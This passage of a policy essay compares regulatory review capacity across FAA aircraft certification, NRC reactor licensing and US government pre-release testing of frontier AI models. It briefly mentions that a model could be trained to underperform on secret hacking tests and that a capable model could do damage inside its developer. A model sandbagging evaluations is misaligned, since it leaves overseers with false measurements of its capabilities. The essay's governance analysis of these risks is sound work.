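Because Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks, they checked similar aircraft, so any large differences in their findings would probably have been due to who did the checking. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported that their findings had been comparable over the previous eight months, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates from July 20.

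That is better evidence than either side's general assurances, but the announcement includes no numbers. Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, so it had a strong reason to be careful. Comparable findings also do not show that either side would have caught a hidden fault like the missing bolts.

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argued that inspectors could now spend more time finding problems earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The door plug accident supports that argument. At 47 aircraft a month, the FAA would otherwise have had to issue 564 MAX certificates a year. Whether safety improves will depend on whether the agency uses the time that way.

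### Did closer review become a bottleneck?

The FAA never took all design approval away from Boeing's unit, but it examined new designs much more closely. Three airliners show how long approval took.

| Aircraft | When Boeing first expected it to enter service | Design approval |
|---|---|---|
| 737-7, the smallest MAX | 2019 | August 3, 2026 |
| 737-10, the largest MAX | 2020 or 2021 | October 20, 2026 |
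| 777-9, a new long-haul version of the 777 | 2020 | Still in testing in late October 2026 |

For the 737-7, the FAA (2026) performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments, pilot alerts and assumptions about human behavior. The agency said the review lasted almost a decade. The certification program required nearly 700 hours of test flights and tens of thousands of pages of documents, according to Boeing's *FAA certifies 737-7* (2026).

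*FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026) attributes the 737-10's delay to the crashes, the overhaul of certification and problems with the system that keeps ice off the engines. Boeing had found that in rare conditions this system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. In 2023 the company asked the FAA to exempt the 737-7 from some safety rules while it developed a fix. It withdrew the request in January 2024, after the door plug accident, and approval came about two and a half years later. Boeing was responsible for much of that wait, because it had to redesign and test a faulty system. The FAA would also have had to review the fix, but even with more reviewers it could not have approved the new design before Boeing produced it.

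The delay in the earlier years is harder to divide between the FAA and Boeing. In September 2022 the FAA told Boeing that it had accepted just under 10 percent of the 737-7's system safety assessments, which analyze what happens when equipment fails. About 70 percent were under review or revision, some probably waiting for FAA engineers and others for Boeing to correct them. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) quotes a Boeing executive who named the pandemic and "the transition to new certification processes" among the difficulties.

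On July 28, 2026, the 737-10 had completed flight testing but only 32 percent of its system safety assessments, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). The company still had to submit its final documents to the FAA, which approved the aircraft 12 weeks later. The FAA's final review therefore did not cause the aircraft's five-year delay. That review may have gone quickly because the agency had just approved similar systems on the 737-7.

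Flight testing was not the main constraint either. By November 2023 the 737-10 had flown nearly 1,000 hours, according to FLYING's *Boeing 737 Max 10 Clears Significant FAA Hurdle*, and Boeing then expected approval in 2024. If the final total of about 2,060 hours includes those flights, the three test aircraft flew only about 33 hours a month combined over the next 32 months. Boeing must have spent much of that time waiting for redesigned systems, test results or FAA permission to begin the next phase, which came only in January 2026.

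Congress contributed to the uncertainty. The 2020 act barred the FAA from approving, after December 27, 2022, any airliner without a modern pilot alerting system. The 737-7 and 737-10 were still unapproved as that date approached, so Congress exempted them but required a better way to detect false readings of the aircraft's angle and a way for pilots to silence false warnings. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the 737-10's approval started the deadlines for adding these features to the rest of the MAX fleet. Some of the delay therefore led to safety improvements that will reach thousands of aircraft already in service or on order.

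Both Boeing and the FAA contributed to the 777-9's delay. Boeing paused test flights in 2024 after finding cracks in parts that connect the engines to the wings. The FAA also authorizes certification flight tests in phases, and on October 27, 2026, Boeing's chief executive said the agency had still not authorized the company to complete them, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). Authorization depends on both the quality of Boeing's documents and the time FAA staff have to read them, so the wait alone is not enough to tell whether the documents were inadequate or the staff had too little time.

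Closer review probably added time to all three projects, but Boeing's technical problems caused much of the delay to the two MAX models. The evidence does not show how much sooner the work would have finished with more FAA engineers. Some of the added time may not recur, because Boeing says it now understands the new requirements better and expects this to speed up the certification of future aircraft.

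The wait for approval reduced deliveries less than it might seem, because Boeing could still build the MAX versions that the FAA had already certified. In mid-2026 it had about 4,840 undelivered MAX orders, more than eight years of production at 47 a month, so the factory's output limited how many MAXs airlines received overall. Late approval did harm airlines that needed the smallest or largest model.

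### Whether delegation can be reversed

The FAA could take back the final check on each aircraft because inspectors had a defined procedure to follow, and because Boeing was not delivering any MAXs when the FAA took over the checks on that model. The FAA did all the final checks itself for about six years on the MAX and more than three on the 787. This took up time that inspectors could have spent on the production line, where they might have had a better chance of catching mistakes like the missing bolts.

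Taking back design work was much harder. The FAA had far too few engineers to replace Boeing's unit members, so it took back selected findings and supervised the people who made the rest. In February 2024 the expert panel warned that managers could still retaliate against unit members, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years.

The FAA can withdraw Boeing's authority again if quality falls. That will be easier if its inspectors still do final checks and can compare their results with Boeing's, as they did when the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks.

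## Reactor licensing under deadlines, 2009 to 2026

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA examined new airliners more closely and approvals took longer. Congress and two presidents pushed the nuclear regulator to move faster.

The push followed a disappointing nuclear revival. From 2007 companies applied to build more than two dozen reactors under Part 52, the system of advance approvals created in 1989. The NRC licensed 14 reactors at eight sites, but companies have finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Cheap natural gas and weak growth in electricity demand removed the reason to build most of the others.

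### How long recent reviews took

Vogtle's owners applied in March 2008 for a combined license to build and run the two reactors, and received it in February 2012. The NRC had certified the reactors' Westinghouse design in 2006, but Westinghouse was still revising it, and the NRC approved the revised version less than two months before it issued the license. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. E&E News' *Biden signs a big nuclear bill. Can it remake the industry?* puts the cost at $30 billion. Licensing took less than a quarter of the 16 years between the application and the start of the second reactor.

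NuScale, an Oregon company, applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small reactor that could be built in modules in a factory. Its application was about 12,000 pages long, and the company says it spent about $500 million and two million working hours preparing it. NRC staff spent about 115,000 hours on the first of six review phases alone. At the agency's rate of roughly $270 an hour, that phase would have cost NuScale about $31 million. The staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, but certification also required a formal rule, which took until January 2023. In November 2023, NuScale's first customer, a group of western utilities, canceled its project because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far.

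The NRC refused an application from Oklo, a California company that wanted to build a very small reactor in Idaho. After 22 months, it decided that Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and which parts of the plant mattered most for safety. Oklo could apply again.

| Project | What the company wanted | Applied | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | Combined license | March 2008 | Granted, February 2012 | 46 |
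| NuScale, original design | Design certification | December 2016 | Safety evaluation finished, August 2020 | 44 |
| Oklo | Combined license | March 2020 | Refused, January 2022 | 22 |
| NuScale, more powerful design | Design approval | January 2023 | Granted, May 2025 | 29 |
| Kairos Power, Hermes 2 | Construction permit for test reactors | July 2023 | Granted, November 2024 | 16 |
| TerraPower, Kemmerer | Construction permit for a power reactor | March 2024 | Granted, March 2026 | 23 |

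The table compares different kinds of approval, and a construction permit needs a less complete design than a combined license. NuScale's later design resembled its first, and Hermes 2 resembled a reactor that the NRC had already reviewed for the same company. Even so, reviews were clearly getting shorter before May 2025, when President Trump ordered the NRC to decide within fixed deadlines.

### Billing by the hour

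The NRC charges applicants for each hour its staff spend on their application, at a rate of $318 in fiscal 2025. Critics argue that this rewards slow reviews. In an order quoted in Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, the president accuses the agency of using long timelines to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development."

The NRC has less financial incentive to prolong reviews than that accusation implies. Congress sets the agency's budget and requires it to collect nearly all of that money from the industry, through hourly fees and annual fees on existing licensees. If the NRC bills an applicant for more hours, it collects less in annual fees, so its total income stays about the same. But hourly billing gives the agency no financial reason to hurry either, and applicants pay for any time its staff waste.

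NRC officials have long replied that incomplete applications cause much of the delay. Oklo's case supports them, and so does NuScale's second application, which the NRC did not accept for full review until July 2023 because information was missing. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, still stresses the need for "high-quality applications," according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). However, whether an application is complete depends on how much information the reviewers ask for, and with an unfamiliar type of reactor, neither they nor the applicant may know at the start how much that will be.

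### From milestones to deadlines

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which Trump signed in January 2019, required the NRC to set a schedule for each kind of review and to report when it finished a safety evaluation late. A late review had no automatic consequence for the application. The act also required the agency to write licensing rules suited to new types of reactor by the end of 2027. Electricity Forum's *US nuclear innovation act becomes law* reports that the act capped the annual fees on operating reactors.

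The ADVANCE Act followed in July 2024. Utility Dive gives the votes as 393 to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The act made four changes that bear on review capacity:

- Companies developing advanced reactors pay a lower hourly rate, $148 when it took effect in October 2025, because the fee no longer covers most of the agency's overhead. On a review of 50,000 hours, this cuts the bill from $15.9 million to $7.4 million.
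- The NRC can hire specialists more quickly for posts that are hard to fill, and can pay bonuses.
- For certain combined licenses, the staff must finish their technical review within 18 months of accepting the application, and the commissioners must decide within 25. The company has to use a design the NRC has already approved and build at or next to an existing nuclear site.
- The NRC had to rewrite its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

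The new mission statement, adopted in January 2025, commits the agency to "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. Safety remains part of the mission, but the word "enabling" gives critics some reason to fear a return to the AEC's double role of promoting and regulating reactors.

Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on May 23, 2025, went much further. It requires a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within 12 months on one to keep an existing reactor running. Both periods start at the "first required step in the regulatory process." The NRC must enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can recover, and it can pause them only if the applicant is at fault. The order also gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete overhaul of its regulations and 18 months to finish it.

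The NRC's current schedules use the same numbers as the order but allow more time. According to the NRC, they run from the day it accepts an application as complete until its staff finish the safety evaluation, so they leave out the initial check and the commissioners' final decision. The agency has put off making the order's deadlines binding until a later rule.

### What happens if the NRC is late

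If the deadline passes, the review continues. The reactor does not get a license automatically, and the company does not lose its application. The 2019 act requires the NRC to report late safety evaluations. Under caps that took effect in August 2026, the agency can't charge an applicant for further work once the applicant's bill reaches the cap.

This penalty is mild. The NRC still has to recover most of its budget, so other licensees or taxpayers would presumably cover the hours it could not bill. Fees also accrue only for hours worked, so a thorough review of a difficult design can reach the cap quickly, while time spent waiting in a queue does not count toward it. The caps could therefore do more to limit the depth of reviews than to shorten the wait.

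Arguments over incomplete applications will also matter more, because an applicant's failure can excuse a late decision. In August the NRC told its staff how to manage the caps, including examples of what might count as such a failure.

### Results by December 2026

TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, is building a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, that uses liquid sodium instead of water as a coolant. The NRC accepted its application in May 2024 and originally planned to finish the safety evaluation in 27 months. It shortened the schedule after Trump's order and, by its own count, finished in about 18. The commissioners granted the construction permit in March 2026, 23 months after TerraPower applied and five months more than the order now allows for a new reactor. The company will also need an operating license before it can load fuel.

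The NRC has also been quick to renew licenses for existing reactors. In May, the NRC (2026) reported that it had renewed the licenses of 18 reactors in a year and had reviewed the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, its fastest review ever. Part of the overall gain in speed comes from shorter environmental reviews. Power Magazine reports that, unlike full studies, these reviews include no public meeting or chance to comment on a draft, so objectors must use the formal hearing process.

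In March 2026 the NRC also completed Part 53, the licensing rules required by the 2019 act, almost two years early. The older rules were written for water-cooled reactors, so developers of other types had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 sets safety standards that any type can meet and lets a company complete licensing in stages, according to the NRC (2026). It should save staff time on exemptions. TerraPower received its permit under the older rules, so Part 53 did not cause that result.

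The overhaul of the regulations fell well behind schedule. In March officials said they were on target for the deadline of November 23, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May the agency had finished only five of 27 planned rules. By the start of September there were 28 rules on the list kept by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports nuclear power, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The NRC had published about ten of them in final form. At least half were not due until 2027, so no more than 14 would be final by the deadline if the rest came out on schedule.

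The true number is probably lower, because some of the autumn rules were also delayed. The late rules include most of those that matter most for safety, such as the rules on radiation limits, microreactors, and reactor licensing and siting. Many of the early ones dealt with procedure, such as hearings and requests for public records. In September Nieh told Reuters that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

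The NRC normally finishes three to six rules a year and takes five to seven years to complete each. By Little's law, it would usually have 15 to 42 in progress, so the 33 it was working on in May were not an unusual number. The strain comes from trying to finish them in about two years, which would require roughly three to five times its normal rate. The agency moved staff from lower-priority work and used AI to help sort public comments.

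The White House added to the delay. Since February 2025 the NRC has had to send its significant rules to the president's budget office, where a review takes 70 days on average, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The office reviews each rule again before it becomes final. If the second review takes as long as the first, the two take about a quarter of the 18 months the president allowed.

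### Losing staff while speeding up

The NRC faces tighter deadlines with fewer people, whereas the FDA's review staff nearly doubled while it met its first user fee deadlines. Trump's order required the NRC to cut staff as part of a reorganization, though it allowed for growth in the offices that license new reactors. By late summer 2025, nearly 200 of the agency's about 2,800 people had reportedly left, or roughly 7 percent. The NRC did not discuss staff cuts in its public account of the order's first year.

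If experienced reviewers leave first, departures could damage licensing more than one would expect from their number, because a new engineer needs years to learn how a reactor can fail. But some of those who left may have worked in administration, and moving reviewers to new reactor applications can protect those reviews, though it takes the reviewers away from other work.

Congress has begun to address the problem through a wider permitting law, which the president signed on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). One of the law's four nuclear provisions concerns NRC pay, and supporters expect it to help the agency recruit and keep qualified staff. Another changes the procedures for licensing hearings. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance welcomed both provisions before the law passed, in its *NIA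 Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*.

### A route through the Energy Department

Some developers can now run their first reactor without an NRC license. The Department of Energy has long had authority over reactors built for its own research. A separate order in May 2025 directed it to use that authority for private companies' test reactors and to have at least three reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by July 4, 2026. The department selected 11 projects for its Reactor Pilot Program and shortened its approval process.

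The Department of Energy (2026) reports that four reactors met the date, one each from Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics. Aalo says it went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. Three of the four belonged to the pilot program. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026), Deployable Energy instead took part through the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, which the department set up in March to keep this route open.

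These reactors show that a small company can build and start a test reactor quickly when the government wants it to. They are much weaker evidence of how fast anyone could safely approve a power plant. Aalo and Antares ran their tests at zero power, meaning the chain reaction produced almost no heat. Such a test checks how the core behaves but not whether the cooling system can cope with normal operation or an accident. A test reactor at a remote federal laboratory also puts far fewer people at risk than a commercial plant near a town.

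The companies will need an NRC license to sell power commercially. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants use analyses and test data from reactors authorized by the Energy Department or the military. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. If the data are good, reviewers can avoid repeating work. But the Energy Department both promotes and authorizes these reactors, so the NRC needs enough time and expertise to question what it receives. The December law should make that easier, because it requires more openness about the department's safety standards and approvals.

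### The dispute over safety

Defenders of the faster reviews argue that much of the old process added time without adding safety. Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's main trade group, says that efficiency "often enhances safety" by keeping reviewers' attention on the most important risks. Nieh denies that the agency is rushing. He says its staff had discussed many of the changes for years and will spend more than 18 months reviewing an application if safety requires it.

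The record up to 2025 gives this view some support. The NRC was reviewing reactors faster before it had fixed deadlines or lost many staff, partly because it could reuse earlier work, as it had with the identical SNUPPS plants in the 1970s. TerraPower's review is a stronger test because the design was new to the NRC. Nobody has shown that the agency missed a serious problem in that review, but no outside reviewer has published a full comparison with slower reviews.

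Critics worry more about who controls the agency and who can challenge its staff. Trump fired commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works on nuclear security, said the president's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. Nieh rejected this, saying the commissioners still make their decisions and take responsibility for them. But a commissioner who can be fired for displeasing the president has a reason to avoid unpopular delays, even if nobody interferes in a particular case.

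The public can also see less of the commission's work. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that favors nuclear power, told senators that the NRC no longer publishes all of its commissioners' votes, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). White thought the agency was doing good work but wanted to be able to verify it.

The NRC is also reducing one of its own checks. In November 2026 it announced a rule that limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who review applications separately from the staff, to safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supports the change. The rule could free the experts from routine cases.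 But someone must decide in advance which issues are novel, and the FAA gave MCAS too little attention partly because Boeing had not identified it as significant.

The critics worry mostly about what may happen next, because the changes they object to are recent or unfinished. TerraPower's review is poor evidence of those changes' effects, since the staff did it largely under the old rules and with the full advisory committee. The danger is greatest if the staff must review a novel design by a firm deadline with too few specialists.

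Accident records cannot show for a long time whether hurried reviews made reactors less safe. TerraPower's plant will not run before about 2030, and Robinson's renewed license makes no difference until that year, when the old one would have expired. Serious accidents are also very rare. The NRC's benchmark for severe core damage is a chance of one in 10,000 per reactor each year. At that rate, ten new reactors running for ten years would have about a 1 percent chance of at least one such accident. If hurried reviews tripled the risk, the chance would be about 3 percent, and there would still most likely be no accident.

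Evidence from construction and inspections will come sooner. If reviews have become too shallow, builders and inspectors should find more design errors after approval, and the NRC should have to order more changes to half-built plants. Those numbers will be hard to interpret if the agency also inspects less, and it has already begun to reduce oversight of plants it considers to be performing well.

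## Government testing windows for new AI models

No American law requires developers to get government approval before releasing an AI model. Since June 2026, the government has asked developers to let it spend up to 30 days testing their most capable models before release. Several bills in Congress would make testing compulsory.

### From licensing proposals to a voluntary test

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing by an independent oversight body, but Congress did not enact it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, a weaker requirement than licensing. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

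The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers. In 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the consulting firm EY, the administration announced on May 5, 2026, that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to models before release.

By then officials wanted to go further. In April Anthropic had limited the release of its model Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that this alarmed Washington and led the White House to back some safety measures. In May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the process under consideration to FDA drug approval.

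An early draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects." He also said he was worried about America's lead over China. Trump had taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The order he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days. Politico called this the industry's "latest victory" (quoted in Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

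### What the June order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is narrower than the comparison with drug approval suggests. It requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet this definition.

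Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners." These are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early to strengthen their defenses. Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get access, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order does not set how long the partners have the model before the public does.

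Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could give the government three days and still comply with the order. Giving it no time at all would break no law. The order expressly denies that it authorizes any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The law firm WilmerHale points out in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government has no veto and developers still decide when to release a model. Hassett's comparison therefore fails on the most important point, since the FDA can keep a drug off the market.

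### Testing in practice

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House announced on August 3 that they had met the deadline. It did not publish the document. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose who had seen the framework.

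CBS News reported that the framework was still secret on September 10. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and soon received 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found very little in them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

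Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to underperform on them and criminals could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to how long a test lasts, who can see the results or what happens when a model does badly. The FDA publishes its review goals and reports each year on whether it met them. Without similar figures for AI, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has a backlog or how thoroughly it examines models. Small developers also cannot prepare for rules they don't know. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) adds that large companies had seen the framework while most open-source developers had not.

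The process may also be less voluntary than it looks. The administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model. A company can legally refuse such a request, but it may want government contracts or help with other problems. WilmerHale expects the government to add parts of the framework to its purchasing rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" the administration's approach. An informal system like this can delay a model without giving its developer a written reason or a right of appeal.

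The order does not mention CAISI, which has the testing agreements with developers and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency responsible for the framework, and they consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. WilmerHale advised developers to check how the new framework would interact with their CAISI agreements and whether it might supplement them. If two groups of officials test the same model for different dangers, the work can go faster, but each group may leave out a danger because it assumes the other has covered it.

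CAISI's staffing would matter much more if testing were compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposal for compulsory testing, argues that a requirement to test before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. The center would need enough people and tools to keep up with every release.

### The bills in Congress

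Opponents have blocked one bill that would have given the government 45 days' access to new models, compared with the order's maximum of 30. Three other bills were under discussion in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one |
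|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, revised text released in November | Independent verification organizations | By blocking a dangerous model, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Independent verification organizations | By withholding the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | By enforcing federal safety standards, blocking a release or issuing an emergency order to halt |

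Independent verification organizations are private bodies authorized to check a developer's safety claims.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and others. The bill ties a developer's duties, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents, to its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte's office said in a statement that basing coverage on AI research spending would spare smaller firms. Trahan's November revision lets states set stricter rules and adds self-improving AI to the list of catastrophic risks, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision.

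Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill is the closest of the three to drug approval. Private bodies would do the testing, but a developer would need the government's consent for each model release.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with current sponsors from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced its outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would have government evaluators test models both before a company used them internally and before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." CAISI could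 use those powers to hold developers to an oversight-limited pace, no faster than people can check their work.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If Google kept up its autumn 2026 pace of four models in seven weeks, it would release more than 40 during those 18 months. A new testing office would need much of that time to hire and train people, so an earlier start might produce only a backlog. The office could avoid this by starting with the few most capable models and adding others as its staff grew.

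Developers have their own proposals, including a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. The Next Web reported in October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Such evidence would be hard to gather in a few weeks of testing.

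All these bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has already published principles that include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

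### Designing a review clock

A bill's effect would depend heavily on how it measured the time for testing. The FDA's clock for a new compound starts 60 days after the application arrives, and the NRC's starts once the agency accepts an application as complete. Both rules protect reviewers from incomplete files, but the published review time leaves out part of the wait. Under the June order, the 30 days count back from a release date that the developer chooses, so if testers spend the first week getting secure access to the model, they have 23 days left. Starting the clock when testers have working access would give them the full testing period and give the developer a reason to arrange access quickly.

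The government must also decide what can extend the testing window. The FDA can take three more months if a company submits major new data. Similarly, an AI developer might retrain a model or change its safeguards during the test. If the deadline stays fixed, some results will apply to a version that nobody will release. If every change restarts the window, the developer has a reason to delay fixing problems until the test is over. One short extension for changes large enough to affect the results would be a reasonable compromise, though the government would have to define in advance which changes qualify.

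What happens when the testing window expires matters more than how many days it lasts. Under the June order, the developer can go ahead when the time is up. That is weaker than the 1938 drug law, under which the FDA could refuse a drug within 60 days. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, a late decision would normally keep the model off the market, as it has with drugs since 1962. A law that only lets the government block a model also favors the developer, because the government has to find a problem and act on it in time. An overloaded office would let risky models through if developers can proceed by default, and hold up harmless ones if they need approval first. In either case, a firm deadline could push decisions into its last days, as happened at the FDA.

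Legislators could also set different defaults for different models. A model that did little better than its predecessor on the hacking tests could be released when the testing window closed, while one that crossed a danger threshold could need explicit consent. That would direct scarce testers to the models most likely to do harm. However, this approach relies on the first quick measurement being accurate, and a developer would have an interest in a low score.

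The June order charges developers nothing for testing and depends on money from Congress. If Google had paid the FDA's current fee of about $4.6 million for each of its four models, the government would have collected about $18.4 million. At $200,000 per employee, that would pay about 92 people for a year, although AI specialists may cost much more. Companies that spend billions on computing could easily afford such a fee. But the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, so a testing office funded by their fees would depend on each of them far more than the FDA depends on any one drug company.

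Finally, a testing window that applies only before public release doesn't cover a company's internal use of the model. A developer can use a new model for its own coding and research for months before releasing it. If the model is good at hacking, it could also do damage from inside the company. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organizations in asking Senate leaders for mandatory independent evaluations before both internal and external use (ARI 2026). Covering internal use would be much more intrusive, because developers constantly produce and try out intermediate versions of a model. Lawmakers would have to specify which versions needed testing.

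### How many models would be under test at once

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted that month in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Little's law shows how much work that would create for testers. Seven weeks is 49 days, so with a 30-day test the average number of Google models under test would be:

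4/49 models per day × 30 days ≈ 2.4 models

The same calculation works for the other periods that officials and legislators have considered. The last column shows the result if five developers each release models as often as Google did.

| Length of test | Under test at once, one developer | Under test at once, five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.4 | 12 |
| 45 days | 3.7 | 18 |
| 90 days | 7.3 | 37 |

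These figures assume that the pace of those seven weeks continues, that every model is capable enough to need a test, that each test takes the full period, and that testing starts as soon as a model arrives. The first two assumptions probably make the numbers too high, because those weeks may have been unusually busy and a developer's smaller models might fall below the NSA's threshold. The average for one developer also falls to 1.8 if the seven weeks run from the first release to the fourth, since they then contain only three gaps between releases.

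The last assumption probably makes the numbers too low. If there are too few testers, models also wait in a queue, which adds to the number in the system. Suppose a proper test needs ten people for the full 30 days. Testing twelve models at once would then require 120 testers, and an office with 60 could test models only half as fast as they arrived. It would have to shorten the tests, let models through untested or let the backlog grow.

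A longer testing window delays releases and can also require more staff. Extending the window from 30 days to 90 triples the number of models under test at any one time, which triples the staff needed to give each model the same daily attention. If the number of testers stays the same, each model gets no more of their time than before. Shortening the window from 90 days to 30 may therefore have reduced scrutiny less than it appears, provided the government did not have enough staff to make use of the full 90 days.

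### Anthropic's own waits

One developer, Anthropic, has imposed delays on itself. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

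The following month, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly 5 to 7 percent of its length. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can yet check against events, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors have made no matching commitment.

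The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses the six weeks to fix security weaknesses, because its next model would then be safer whatever its competitors do. The 14-day wait is shorter than the government's window but covers a model's use inside the company, which the June order does not. It would give staff time to find a problem before the model helps build its successor. But Anthropic can end the experiment at any time, and it has the strongest reason to do so if a competitor pulls ahead.

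### Would a mandatory wait repeat the drug lag?

Opponents of compulsory testing can point to the drug lag that critics blamed on the 1962 drug law. The FDA had 180 days to act, yet by the late 1970s approval took about 20 months. An AI testing office would also be blamed more for bad approvals than for slow ones. If an approved model helped criminals shut down a hospital, there would be hearings, but few people would learn what a delayed model might have done for them. An office with the power to refuse approval could therefore become steadily slower, even if the law gave it only 30 days.

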